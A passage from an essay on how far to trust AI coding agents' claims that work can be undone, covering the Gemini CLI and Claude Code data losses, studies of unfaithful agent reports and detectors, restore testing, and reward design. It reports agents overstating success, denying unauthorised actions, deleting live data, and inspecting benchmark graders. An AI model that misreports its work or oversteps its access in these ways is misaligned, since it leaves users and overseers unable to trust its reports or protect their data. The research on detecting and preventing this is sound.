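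To tell these apart, an investigator needs the disk to check whether the claim is true, and the transcript up to the moment of the report to see what information the agent had. The Replit agent's false statement about rollback can't be placed in the table, because Lemkin published only a paraphrase.

Many people reserve the word "lie" for a statement meant to deceive. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, one commenter argued that language models can't lie because they have no intentions. Another replied that a model can have objectives, that deception sometimes advances them, and that "lying" is a reasonable word for it. The definition above avoids this dispute, but it can be harsh, because the "disk full" message might be one line among thousands that the agent received an hour earlier. The case for calling the report a lie is stronger if the agent acted on the message, for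 example by deleting old files to make room, and then reported a backup without running the dump again.

### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out coding agents, asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's account of what happened next.

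The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and then moving the files. It ran mkdir, which failed to create the folder. The agent carried on as if the folder existed and tried to move the files into it. According to Gupta, Windows treats a move to a missing folder as a rename, so each file in turn took the folder's name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained.

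Reading the disk would have exposed the mistake at several points:

1. After running mkdir, the agent could have listed the parent folder and seen that the new folder wasn't there.
2. Before moving everything, it could have moved one file and looked for it at the destination.
3. After the first move command, the subfolders were still in the old folder, according to a commenter who had read the posted session. The agent went on to move them separately. A look at the destination would have shown that the files had not arrived, while the subfolders were still safe.
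4. When the moves ended, it could have compared the number of files at the destination with the number it had started with. This would have been too late to prevent the loss, but Gupta would have learned of it from the agent.

Instead, Gupta found out when he looked for the new folder himself. He asked the agent to reverse its actions, and it tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed. It concluded that something had gone wrong only after that attempt.

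The agent may have been unable to make some of these checks. It wrote afterwards that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder, and the destination was outside that folder. One commenter suspected that the same constraints had made mkdir fail. But an agent that can't see the destination can still report that it ran the command and doesn't know whether the folder exists.

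The agent assumed without evidence that the files had reached the new folder, and by Gupta's account they had not. Whether the agent had evidence against this assumption depends on what mkdir returned. If the agent received an error message and ignored it, it had evidence that the folder was missing, though a misreading seems more likely than deceit.

The agent then called the loss an "unacceptable, irreversible failure", but it also wrote that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and that it could search only the project folder. By its own account, it had not looked where the files were most likely to be, so its claim that they were unrecoverable was unsupported, even if it was true.

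### What is uncertain about Gupta's account

This is one user's report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025 and describes it with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and that AI had helped with the technical analysis.

The claim that files were overwritten is the weakest part. Microsoft's documentation for the move command doesn't describe this happening. According to that documentation, the command asks before replacing an existing file unless it is running from a batch script. One commenter on Hacker News said that moving many files to a missing folder would fail with an error, and another said that Windows would create the folder. In PowerShell, another Windows command line, the first file takes the missing folder's name and the command then reports that a file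 of that name already exists, according to Microsoft. None of these behaviors would destroy nearly all the files.

If the files had overwritten one another as Gupta describes, the last one should have remained under the name "anuraag_xyz project". A commenter looked for that file in the posted output and did not find it. The agent fairly clearly acted on an unchecked assumption, but it is unclear what happened to the files.

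Other users have described similar losses. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user wrote that a script had overwritten the files during a bulk rename, and that the agent had not checked for duplicate names or counted the files before or after. Listing the proposed names first would have revealed the collisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects more complaints, including one that Gemini CLI deleted files after the user had told it to change nothing else. These reports make Gupta's story more plausible, but they are also users' accounts.

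### Why confessions are weak evidence

When Gupta's agent failed to recover the files, it wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". A model generates a confession like this, as it does its other reports, from the text in its context, which now includes the user's complaint. It has no separate record of the computation that led to the earlier command, so the confession is not a first-hand explanation, though readers naturally take it as one.

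*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper about AI research agents, notes that models' stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced their answers, even when they have no incentive to deceive. One Hacker News commenter suggested demonstrating this by writing a false history of a model's actions and then asking the model why it took them. According to the commenter, the model will give reasons for things it never did.

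Another commenter defended asking the model what happened, because it can read the whole conversation, including tool output that some programs hide from the user, and can quickly find a truncated result or a failed command. This is a good reason to ask, since the user can check the answer. Gupta could look for the missing folder himself, but he couldn't check the agent's statement that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful. Its explanation that mkdir "likely failed silently" was openly a guess.

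An agent's admission that it made a false claim can itself be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 395 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users challenged them. For 56 of them, about one in seven, the records did not establish the state of the work, so the researchers could not tell exactly what had been wrong with the claim. An agent that gives way whenever a user objects will sometimes retract a true claim. If it retracts a true claim that a backup exists, the user may abandon a good copy.

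### How often reports go beyond the evidence

Yang and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each. They compared 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that came before them. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went further than the records could support. Of these reports, 57 had three or more such claims.

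The figure combines false claims with unsupported ones, some of which may have been true, so it is not a rate of false reports or of lies. It could also be too low, because it excludes claims that the records could not settle. The sample is biased towards public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, and companies' private work may look different.

The researchers classified the 339 retracted claims that they could settle from the records. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims belonged to more than one category.

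The agents that overstated their results had often done real work. One agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. It announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, but its code skipped the indexes for any table whose key already combined several columns. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A third agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but it relied on a health check of an older version.

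Recovery claims can go wrong in the same ways. An agent might load a dump into an empty test database and promise that a shop could reopen from it, or cite last week's successful restore as evidence that today's backup file will restore.

False recovery claims are probably rare among the 339, however common they actually are, because a claim was included only if a user noticed a problem and objected. A developer may discover a broken plugin within a minute, but a bad backup can go unnoticed until someone needs it.

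*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a survey of users' experiences, suggests that this matters. It studied "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to identify 4,367 that described at least one such failure. Their taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups includes agents that exceed their authority, misrepresent their actions, or use up time and money without making progress.

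About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but the researchers say the Reddit data can show only the range of failures, not how common they are. People choose what to post, and the researchers set their classifier to avoid false alarms, which meant it missed about a third of the failures.

When 73 experienced users were asked about concrete scenarios, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Participants who thought a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as harder to notice than those who had. These ratings are perceptions, not measurements, but a missing backup fits the pattern well.

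### A detector that reads the records

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims automatically. It receives a report and the earlier conversation and tool records. It picks out the claims that the records can test, compares each with the evidence, and returns a verdict with reasons. The categories from the 339 claims guide the comparison. The program receives nothing from after the report, so a user's later complaint can't affect the verdict.

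The researchers compared it with a simpler method, in which the same model received the same material and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
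| False alarms on the other 1,872 claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 is a score that falls when a method misses cases or raises false alarms. Macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector did better on both, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the categories. The "correct" answers were labels that one author assigned and another verified. The researchers acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share some errors.

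In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command had succeeded, but nobody had listed the folder afterwards. FaithDetector flagged the claim, which the researchers counted as a false alarm because the command normally creates the file. A report that a dump is saved relies on the same kind of evidence if it is based only on the dump program ending without an error. The researchers' standard seems reasonable for a log file, but the only copy of a shop's orders justifies the detector's stricter standard, which requires just one file listing.

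Given the shop agent's report, a detector of this kind could find that the agent had dumped only one table, or had used the option that leaves out the rows. It could also flag that the records show no restore, so the promise of a rollback "at any time" goes beyond the evidence.

But the detector couldn't establish that the dump would restore. It reads a description of the system as it was when the agent last looked, and does not open the file or load it into a server. Even a flawless detector would therefore pass the honest error in the first table, where another program deleted the dump after the agent had checked. It would also pass a report consisting only of "the dump command finished without an error", which would be faithful even if the dump were useless.

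If the agent had restored the dump and recorded the result, the detector could check whether the report described that result correctly. The evidence that the backup works would then come from the restore.

### Asking for a more honest report

An easier approach is to change what the agent reads just before it writes its report. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried this in simulated office tasks, using four models with public weights. In cases where an agent had acted without permission, they added a message before its final report. The messages included a reminder, a true log of the agent's activity, and an instruction to be transparent, which they call an evidence contract. Another model then compared each report with the simulation's records.

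The activity log made little difference. When the agent had acted first and asked permission afterwards, false reports fell only from 80% to 71%. The log repeated facts the agents already had in their context, so most of these reports were lies in the sense used here.

The transparency instruction affected the models very differently. False reports fell from 80% to 31% for Muse and from 58% to 47% for Qwen3.8, although the Qwen3.8 result comes from only 36 cases. They hardly changed for Gemma-4 and rose from 16% to 42% for gpt-oss. In one example, gpt-oss had used a colleague's personal access token against the rules. When asked neutrally for a report, it left this out. Under the transparency instruction, which asked it to say more about compliance, it falsely stated that no step had involved a policy violation.

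In a separate test with Muse, where the agents kept working after the unauthorised action, the instruction raised the share of candid reports from 19% to 45%. The share of unauthorised actions followed by a false report fell only slightly, from 31% to 29%, so most of the gain apparently came from reports that would otherwise have omitted the action.

None of these studies measures recovery claims separately. Some of Fayyazi and colleagues' tasks involve backups, but the labels record whether the agent had permission to act and whether it admitted what it did, not whether any data could be restored. Still, the gpt-oss result is a warning for an owner considering adding "state whether you tested the backup" to an agent's instructions. That instruction might lead some models to admit that they ran no test and others to claim a test that never took place. The owner could at least catch the false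 claim by searching the transcript for a restore.

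## What a restore test shows and what it leaves open

An owner who finds a restore in the transcript knows that the agent ran one, but still has to decide how far to trust the backup. Engineers often answer with a saying. An early post by Facebook about backups quotes a common version, "If you haven't tested your backups, you don't have them." *Testing your PostgreSQL backups* (Meyer, 2024), a conference talk by an engineer at the paper-sharing site Academia.edu, quotes another version, known as Schrödinger's backup, which says that nobody knows the condition of a backup until someone attempts a restore.

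Both sayings have a serious argument behind them, but they exaggerate. A dump can be good even if no one has loaded it, and an administrator who has looked at the file already knows something about its condition.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. "This can be undone" means that an attempt to undo it would succeed.
2. The attempt would need many things at once, including a complete file, its encryption key, compatible software, the right permissions, and an application that works with the result.
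3. A log, a file listing or a checksum covers only some of these.
4. All of those checks can therefore pass even though the attempt would fail.
5. A real attempt needs everything on the list, so it fails if anything is missing.

The conclusion is that only an attempt verifies the claim.

The first premise limits the argument to capability claims, as opposed to claims that a backup exists or that data is gone.

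Meyer's experience supports the next three premises, though it also shows that simple checks can catch some failures. The talk lists three kinds of backup failure that Meyer had seen in production. In the first, the backups weren't happening. In the second, the job reported success but had stored an empty file. In the third, everything looked good, but PostgreSQL never finished starting from the restored files. Listing the stored files with their sizes would have caught the first two, but finding the third took a restore.

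The fifth premise is the weakest because a test happens under different conditions from an emergency. A test usually runs while the original system is still healthy, and the backup may depend on that system. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes a loss in February 2026 that an ordinary restore test would not have predicted. Grigorev runs an online course platform on Amazon's cloud and manages it with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of what it has created. While removing duplicates, Claude Code loaded an old list that included the live platform, then used Terraform to destroy everything on that list, including the database that held two and a half years of students' work.

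Amazon had made a snapshot at 2 a.m. that day. A restore test at lunchtime would probably have passed, but by midnight the snapshot had disappeared from the account along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reports that Amazon helped recover the data.

No check, including a restore test, can rule out every way a later restore could fail, so a claim can be verified only in the weaker sense of having enough evidence to act on. A restore test is one of several kinds of evidence, and the question is how much stronger it is than the others.

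### Testing the shop's dump

The strength of a restore test depends on how someone runs it. The shop's owner should first write down what counts as success. Suppose that the restored table must hold all 120,000 orders with their delivery instructions, that the shop can lose at most fifteen minutes of orders, and that it must be selling again within two hours. The test then has eight steps:

1. Prepare an isolated target, such as an empty database on a separate machine that cannot reach the live database, the payment company or the mail server. Otherwise the test copy might email customers about old orders.
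2. Use only the passwords, keys and instructions that people would have in an emergency, and fetch the backup from a place that would survive the loss. Someone who copies a key from the live server during the test hasn't shown that a restore would work without that server.
3. Start a clock and restore the backup, with the software set to stop at the first error.
4. Check the restored database for damaged data and broken references, such as orders whose customers are missing.
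5. Count the records and compare the totals with counts taken at the time of the backup.
6. Look up a few marker records, which are records chosen in advance whose contents are known. They should include some of the oldest and newest.
7. Run the application on the restored data. Google Cloud says that a test must include the whole application and the critical services it depends on.
8. Compare the age of the data and the time taken with the requirements.

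Now suppose that the shop keeps its 2,000 oldest orders in an archive section of the table, and that the agent's dump skipped this section. At 16:00 someone tests the dump, with these invented results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Checksum | Matches the one from 14:00 |
| Restore | Finishes in 12 minutes without an error |
| Damage and broken references | None |
| Number of orders | 118,000 instead of 120,000 |
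| Marker record: an order from that morning | Present, with its delivery instructions |
| Marker record: the shop's first order | Missing |
| Website | Opens and shows recent orders |
| Age of the data | Two hours, against a limit of 15 minutes |
| Time until the shop could sell again | 50 minutes, against a limit of two hours |

An agent that stopped after the restore could honestly report that it had tested the backup successfully. Only the count and the marker record from the archive reveal the missing orders. The count helps only if someone recorded the 14:00 total of 120,000 or can still work it out. The restored table is 2,600 orders short of the live table at 16:00, and the owner would have to know that 600 of those orders arrived after the dump.

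After his loss, Grigorev set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup and counts the rows in one table to show that the database is usable. He doesn't mention an expected row count. Unless someone compares the result with an expected count, a database that had lost 2,000 rows would pass.

Even a perfect result would not cover putting the old delivery instructions back into the live table, which needs its own test.

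### How much evidence one test provides

Illustrative numbers can show how a restore test compares with a simpler check. Suppose 80% of backups like the shop's would work in an emergency. Checking that the file exists passes 99% of the good backups and 70% of the bad ones, since most bad backups still leave a file behind. A restore test passes 98% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Good backups occasionally fail the restore test, for example because the test machine runs out of space.

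| Out of 1,000 backups | File-exists check | Restore test |
|---|---|---|
| Good backups that pass (of 800) | 792 | 784 |
| Bad backups that pass (of 200) | 140 | 10 |
| Chance that a backup that passed is good | 0.85 | 0.987 |

The file-exists check raises the owner's confidence from 0.80 to only 0.85, because bad backups pass it nearly as often as good ones. The restore test raises it to 0.987. Passing a check is strong evidence only if bad backups usually fail it.

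The first objection to the strict view, that checksums, logs and earlier restores are also evidence, is correct. By the same arithmetic, nine independent checks as weak as the file-exists check would together outweigh one restore test. But such checks usually aren't independent. The dump with the missing archive would pass a check of the file listing, the checksum or the dump program's log, so adding the second and third checks provides almost no new evidence about that fault.

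A specialised checker can verify a backup much better than a file listing can. PostgreSQL's verification program, for example, can detect many common problems, though it doesn't replace a test restore.

If the same job's backup restored properly last week, the owner might reasonably start with 0.95 confidence in tonight's backup, instead of 0.80. Finding tonight's file would then raise the figure to about 0.96, which may be enough for a minor change. If the file someone restored on Monday has the same checksum on Friday, it is almost certainly the same file, and the owner needs to worry only about changes to other things the restore depends on, such as the software, the key or the permissions.

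A restore test that checks only that the restore finished without an error is much weaker than the table suggests. It might pass 30% of bad backups. Confidence would then rise to 0.93, so about one in fourteen of the backups that passed would be bad.

### How much a run of tests provides

A restore test covers one copy at one time, but the owner usually wants to know about future backups too. After a series of successful tests, statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate.

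If a share *p* of backups would fail, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, all *n* tests would succeed less than 5% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

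These figures are also illustrative. A single successful restore may be strong evidence about the restored copy, but we can learn very little from it about how often such restores fail. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate below 10% would take a month of nightly tests without a failure, and getting it to 1% would take almost ten months.

Even this is too optimistic for the shop, because its tests would not be independent. The same program dumps the same database every night, and a second program restores it on the same test machine. If the dump always skips the archive and nobody counts the orders, 59 successful tests in a row would all miss the same error. A change on the sixtieth night, such as a software upgrade, could also make the earlier results irrelevant. A company that tests 59 databases chosen at random from thousands comes closer to meeting the formula's assumptions, although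 a fault in the shared test procedure could still affect all of them.

This objection limits the claims a single test can support. It is also a reason to test often, and again after any important change.

### Continuous testing at large companies

Several companies restore their backups automatically and continuously. Facebook (2016) describes a system that does this for its MySQL databases. One component watches for new backups and creates restore jobs. A second assigns each job to a worker machine with its own copy of MySQL. The worker selects a backup, downloads it, loads it, checks the data and then replays later transactions. If a job fails, the system records the stage at which it stopped.

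Choosing the right files to restore can be difficult. Facebook made a full dump of each database every few days, stored only the differences on the days between, and continuously saved a log of transactions. A restore might need all three kinds of file, and checking each one separately wouldn't show that they fit together. The dumps could come from a secondary server while the logs came only from the primary, so Facebook couldn't tell from timestamps which transactions a dump already contained. It compared the transactions' unique identifiers instead.

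In its early post, Facebook wrote that the tests could catch "everything from bugs in MySQL to flaws in our backup process", but gave no numbers. It promised a follow-up on extending the process to tens of thousands of databases. In the summary of a conference talk, Berjak (2019) wrote that Facebook was still backing up every database and continuously restoring the backups.

GitHub (2017) gave each group of database servers a dedicated machine for restoring the latest backup, and ran several restores a day, depending on the amount of data. The restored server then had to rejoin the live group and catch up with the changes it had missed. This is a demanding check because it succeeds only if the system recorded the moment of the backup correctly and can apply every later change. GitHub also tracked how long each restore took.

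Uber began testing restores after admitting that it had no such tests. Its recovery instructions were in unchecked scripts and outdated manuals, nobody ran regular drills, and for some databases the recovery time was unknown. The company now backs up close to 100 petabytes and tests restores on temporary groups of servers. Some tests use databases with known contents, so a program can compare the result byte by byte and reveal a missing record. Others use randomly selected production databases, which provide realistic data but no known contents to compare, so the system checks the integrity of the backup instead. Each kind of test partly makes up for the other's weakness.

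Microsoft restores backups of customers' databases on its Azure SQL service and checks them for damage. *Backup and restore*, a Microsoft training page, says that these automatic tests are continuous. Microsoft also says that automatic alerts about errors in the service have caught more data integrity problems than any other method it describes, including restore tests. This is a good reason to keep other kinds of monitoring, but not to drop restore tests, because an alert about damaged data in a live database is no evidence about whether a backup would load.

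None of these companies reports how many restores it attempted and how many failed, so their accounts don't provide the percentages needed for the calculations above. The accounts do show that continuous testing is feasible at a very large scale and finds real faults, though the engineers who wrote them were describing systems they had built themselves.

Slack's engineers report that in January 2024 an internal dashboard service ran short of disk space and began to fail. The recovery also failed, and staff lost their saved configurations. The team then designed an exercise in which engineers break things on purpose. GitHub similarly crashed a test group of database servers repeatedly to see whether another server would take over. A single failed test stopped all further automated tests until a person had dealt with it. GitHub's engineers still warned that production "always surprises with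 scenarios not covered by tests".

### What testing costs

A restore test needs a machine, storage and someone's attention. For a large database, the machine and storage can be expensive, but the cost depends a good deal on how the owner arranges the test.

Grigorev's nightly restore takes 20 to 30 minutes. A program then stops the new database and keeps it until the next night's restore replaces it. While the database is stopped, Grigorev pays for its storage but not for computing time, and could start it if the live one failed.

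Academia.edu does many of its restore tests as part of routine work. The company has about 100 terabytes of data and needs many read-only replicas to serve its visitors. Its engineers build every new replica from a backup, so a broken backup disrupts that work and someone fixes it. They also restore a copy of production into a staging environment when they need realistic data, which shows that they can start from nothing. For a 15-terabyte database, Meyer gives a recovery time target of six hours, or three times as long if the company has to restore from nothing. A test that measures only the faster recovery could badly mislead someone planning for a restore from nothing.

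Meyer says that Academia.edu trusts Amazon to know what it is doing with the databases it manages, provided the configuration is correct. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the configuration matters. Grigorev's database was on the same Amazon service, and Amazon removed its snapshots because the deletion request included them. Amazon also sells automated restore testing. Amazon Web Services' *Validate recovery readiness with Amazon Backup restore testing* illustrates it with an imaginary company that has a four-hour target and discovers that its restore takes six hours.

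The objection is strongest for data that is easy to replace or too large to restore often. Testing a sample may then be the best option, and some data may not be worth testing at all. The shop's database is small and the business depends on it, so cost is not a good reason to skip testing. Meyer advises teams that find frequent testing daunting to move from never testing to testing once, then once a year, then once a month.

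### Tests that change what they test

A restore test can also do damage. Sometimes just opening a damaged database to inspect it destroys the data needed to repair it.

SQLite, the small database system from the undo experiments, can save new changes in a separate file called a write-ahead log before moving them into the main file. When the last program using the database closes its connection, SQLite moves any remaining changes into the main file and deletes the log, according to SQLite's documentation. SQLite calls this move a checkpoint, which is unrelated to the checkpoints that agents save.

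Opening a SQLite database and closing it again can delete its write-ahead log. This loses nothing if the log is intact, but SQLite stops reading a damaged log at the first entry that fails its checksum. Someone who opens the database only to look at a table may therefore delete the only copy of changes that a specialist could have recovered.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, includes a task built around this danger, in which the agent has to recover a database using its write-ahead log. The study gave 18 combinations of agent program and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks. On the recovery task, 13 of the 18 combinations opened the database before saving the log at least once. Doing so can trigger the automatic clean-up and discard the pages needed for the repair. This is a count of combinations, so it doesn't show what share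 of attempts went wrong.

Five combinations solved the task perfectly in all three attempts, so an agent can avoid the trap. But the researchers flagged 22 actions in which agents inspected the grading system, 19 of them on this task, so some of its scores may reflect knowledge of the grading system as well as skill at recovery.

The safest precaution is to copy the database and its log before opening either, and to experiment only on the copies. Opening the database read-only also helps, because SQLite skips the clean-up if the last program to disconnect had read-only access. The copy must include both files because recent changes may be only in the log. A backup job that copies only the main file can produce a database that opens normally but lacks those changes.

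The other *InfraBench* results suggest checking a restored system again after a restart. Gao and colleagues found that repairs passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair survived a restart or a reapplied configuration. The two sets of checks covered different mixes of tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that one repair in ten stopped working later. In other tasks, some agents deleted live copies of data to force a server to rejoin its group. Someone who checked only that the server was running would have thought the recovery had succeeded.

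Agents passed 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, and all of those checks came from two tasks. Cleaning up also matters after a restore test, because the test database contains real customers' names and addresses. It needs the same protection as the live database until someone deletes it.

Restoring in place is a more obvious danger. If the owner tested the 14:00 dump by loading it over the live database, the test would remove the 600 later orders. By contrast, Microsoft says that a restore in Azure SQL creates a new database under another name and leaves the original alone. The owner can check the new database, then delete it or rename it to replace the original.

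Replit's point-in-time restore is unsuitable as a routine test on a live shop because it irreversibly replaces the live data. Restoring a daily backup is also unsuitable, because only Replit's support staff can then bring the current data back. The read-only view of earlier data is safe, but it doesn't test the restore itself. If someone changes the database's credentials, the view may also no longer show history from before the change. An owner who changes the password after an agent's mistake, which is usually sensible, could therefore be unable to see the data from before the mistake.

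These dangers are a reason to restore from copies to separate targets, but they rarely justify skipping the test. The exception is when only one damaged copy survives and nobody can duplicate it. An expert's inspection may then be better than an attempted restore, but the claim that the data is recoverable must remain unverified for now.

### The version of the thesis that survives

The strict view of recovery claims holds up well only in a narrower form. For data that matters, people should treat a claim that a copy can be restored as verified only after someone has restored that copy to a separate place, under conditions close to those of the emergency, and compared the result with requirements written beforehand. The result applies only to that copy and those conditions. Checksums can show that the copy hasn't changed, but a new key, a software upgrade or a change in permissions is a reason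 to test again.

An agent about to make a small, easily repaired change may reasonably rely on a file listing and last week's restore without further verification. It should then say that it relied on them.

After the test in the example, the shop's agent could report: "I loaded the 14:00 dump into an empty database using the emergency account. It restored without errors but contains only 118,000 of the 120,000 orders. The archived ones are missing. I have not tested putting the delivery instructions back into the live table." The owner would learn that the dump is good enough to recover most of the instructions, and that someone should make another backup before the agent changes anything else.

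## Scoring recovery claims during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and giving each attempt a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

What the model learns depends on what the reward measures. If a grader reads the shop agent's report but never looks at the database, "The backup is saved and the change can be rolled back at any time" will probably score higher than "I saved a dump but have not tested it". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often oversell incomplete work and suggests that such grading may be one cause. The paper doesn't test the idea, but it notes that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

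The paper also raises the possibility that, if the work takes little effort in training, a model will always do what it reports, and the reward will never distinguish doing the work from claiming it. The difference would appear only later, when the work takes more effort. An agent trained on databases whose dumps always load could learn to announce a working backup without checking, so some of the dumps in training have to fail.

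Developers could score recovery claims by running a restore instead of relying on the grader's impression. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains agents this way, so the verifier described here is a design, although researchers have built some of its parts.

### A verifier that attempts the restore

A verifier is a program that compares an agent's claim with the state of the system. For the shop, one round of training could go like this:

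1. Build a disposable shop, save its starting state where the agent can't reach it, and write down what a successful recovery must contain.
2. Let the agent work while simulated customers place orders, so that there are later writes to lose.
3. Extract each recovery claim from the agent's report, with the data, recovery route and user account it refers to.
4. Copy the final environment, including its backups, permissions and simulated hosting company. A fresh copy for each claim keeps one restore from affecting the next.
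5. Run the stated route in the copy, with the precautions of an ordinary restore test.
6. Compare the result with the required state.
7. Reward the agent according to whether its claim was accurate.

In a simulated shop, the trainers know which delivery instructions the 575 later customers would have given, so the verifier can construct the corrected state, which nobody could do in a real shop.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar sequence to test backups of agents' workspaces. It takes a snapshot, makes one legitimate change, corrupts the workspace and restores it. It reports five results separately: whether a backup was available, whether the restored files match byte for byte, whether the workspace passes a health check, how much later work the rollback erased, and how long the restore took. A single pass-or-fail score could hide the erased work. The paper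 also compares backups kept in protected storage with backups kept under the agent's own user account, where an attack can destroy them too. The procedure doesn't test what an agent reports about its backups.

### Scoring each kind of claim

| Claim | What the verifier does | The claim is true if |
|---|---|---|
| "I made a backup" | Opens the file | It contains the data the agent named |
| "This can be undone" | Runs the stated route with the stated account | The result meets the requirements |
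| "Everything is restored" | Compares the agent's final database with the corrected state | They match, including the later orders |
| "The data is gone" | Tries every route in the simulation | All of them fail |
| "I have not tested this" | Searches the transcript for a restore | There is none |

The verifier also has to check reports of "untested". Otherwise an agent could run a restore, see it fail, and avoid a penalty by reporting that it had run no test.

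The trainers can check an agent's claim that "the data is gone" because they built the system and know where they put the copies. They can still overlook a copy. If they delete the dump but forget that PostgreSQL leaves a dropped column's values on disk for a while, the verifier will wrongly accept the claim. In other rounds, only the simulated hosting company can reach the surviving copy. Penalising the claim is fair even then, because the agent could have reported that it had found no way to recover the data.

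The verifier will sometimes penalise an honest error, such as a report about a dump that another program deleted after the agent had checked it. This is hard to avoid because, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, developers usually can't read a model's beliefs and so can't reward honesty directly. They can instead reward true answers, and an agent scored this way does best by giving the answer it believes most likely. The paper warns that evaluators who make mistakes may reward dishonesty instead. For example, if the verifier's test machine kept running out of disk space, agents would learn to report good backups as bad.

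### Setting the penalty

Suppose an agent scores +1 for reporting "recoverable" if the restore works, −1 if it fails, and 0 for reporting "untested". An agent that is 70% sure its backup will restore scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average by reporting "recoverable", so it can beat "untested" without running a test. If the penalty for a failed restore is 9 instead of 1, the same report averages 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2, and the agent does better by reporting "untested". In general, with a penalty of λ, "recoverable" scores higher on average only when the agent's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

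*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this kind of scoring for tests of language models. It shows that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, declining to answer is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviewed used right-or-wrong grading.

A larger penalty also gives an agent more reason to run a restore test. This table reuses the illustrative pass rates from the earlier comparison of a file check with a restore test. The agent starts out 70% sure, reporting a failed check scores 0, and the agent always makes the most profitable true report:

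| What the agent does first | Average score, penalty of 1 | Average score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0 |
| Checks that the file exists | 0.48 | 0 |
| Runs a restore test | 0.67 | 0.55 |

With a penalty of 1, an agent earns only 0.19 points more by running the restore test than by checking for the file. If it also lost 0.2 points for the time a restore takes, it would skip the test. With a penalty of 9, an agent expects to gain from a claim only if it is more than 90% confident. Finding the file doesn't make it that confident, so it can earn points only by running the restore test.

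No single penalty suits every owner, since a scratch file needs much less certainty than the only copy of a shop's orders. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the required confidence level in the instructions. Getting a model to follow that level is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt failed to teach a model to behave differently at different targets, and offers a training method that it says solves this problem.

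*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) instead rewards the investigation itself. In its simulated tasks, a program can calculate exactly what the evidence so far supports. The reward favours gathering more evidence while several answers are still possible, and answering once only one remains. One version of the reward also compares the agent's stated belief with the calculated one. A trainer could reward restore tests the same way, but would have to set how often the simulated backups fail for the program to calculate the right confidence.

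### When penalties make an agent stop answering

The arithmetic assumes an agent that chooses the best option, but training may not produce one. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with a penalty can lead a model to decline almost every question, including those it can answer.

A model can stop answering altogether if answering every question would lose points on average and its decisions about different questions share the same parameters. Penalties for answering hard questions then also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Trainers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But if *p* is the probability of answering, the reward's push and this pull both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so both shrink towards zero as *p* does, and the model stays silent.

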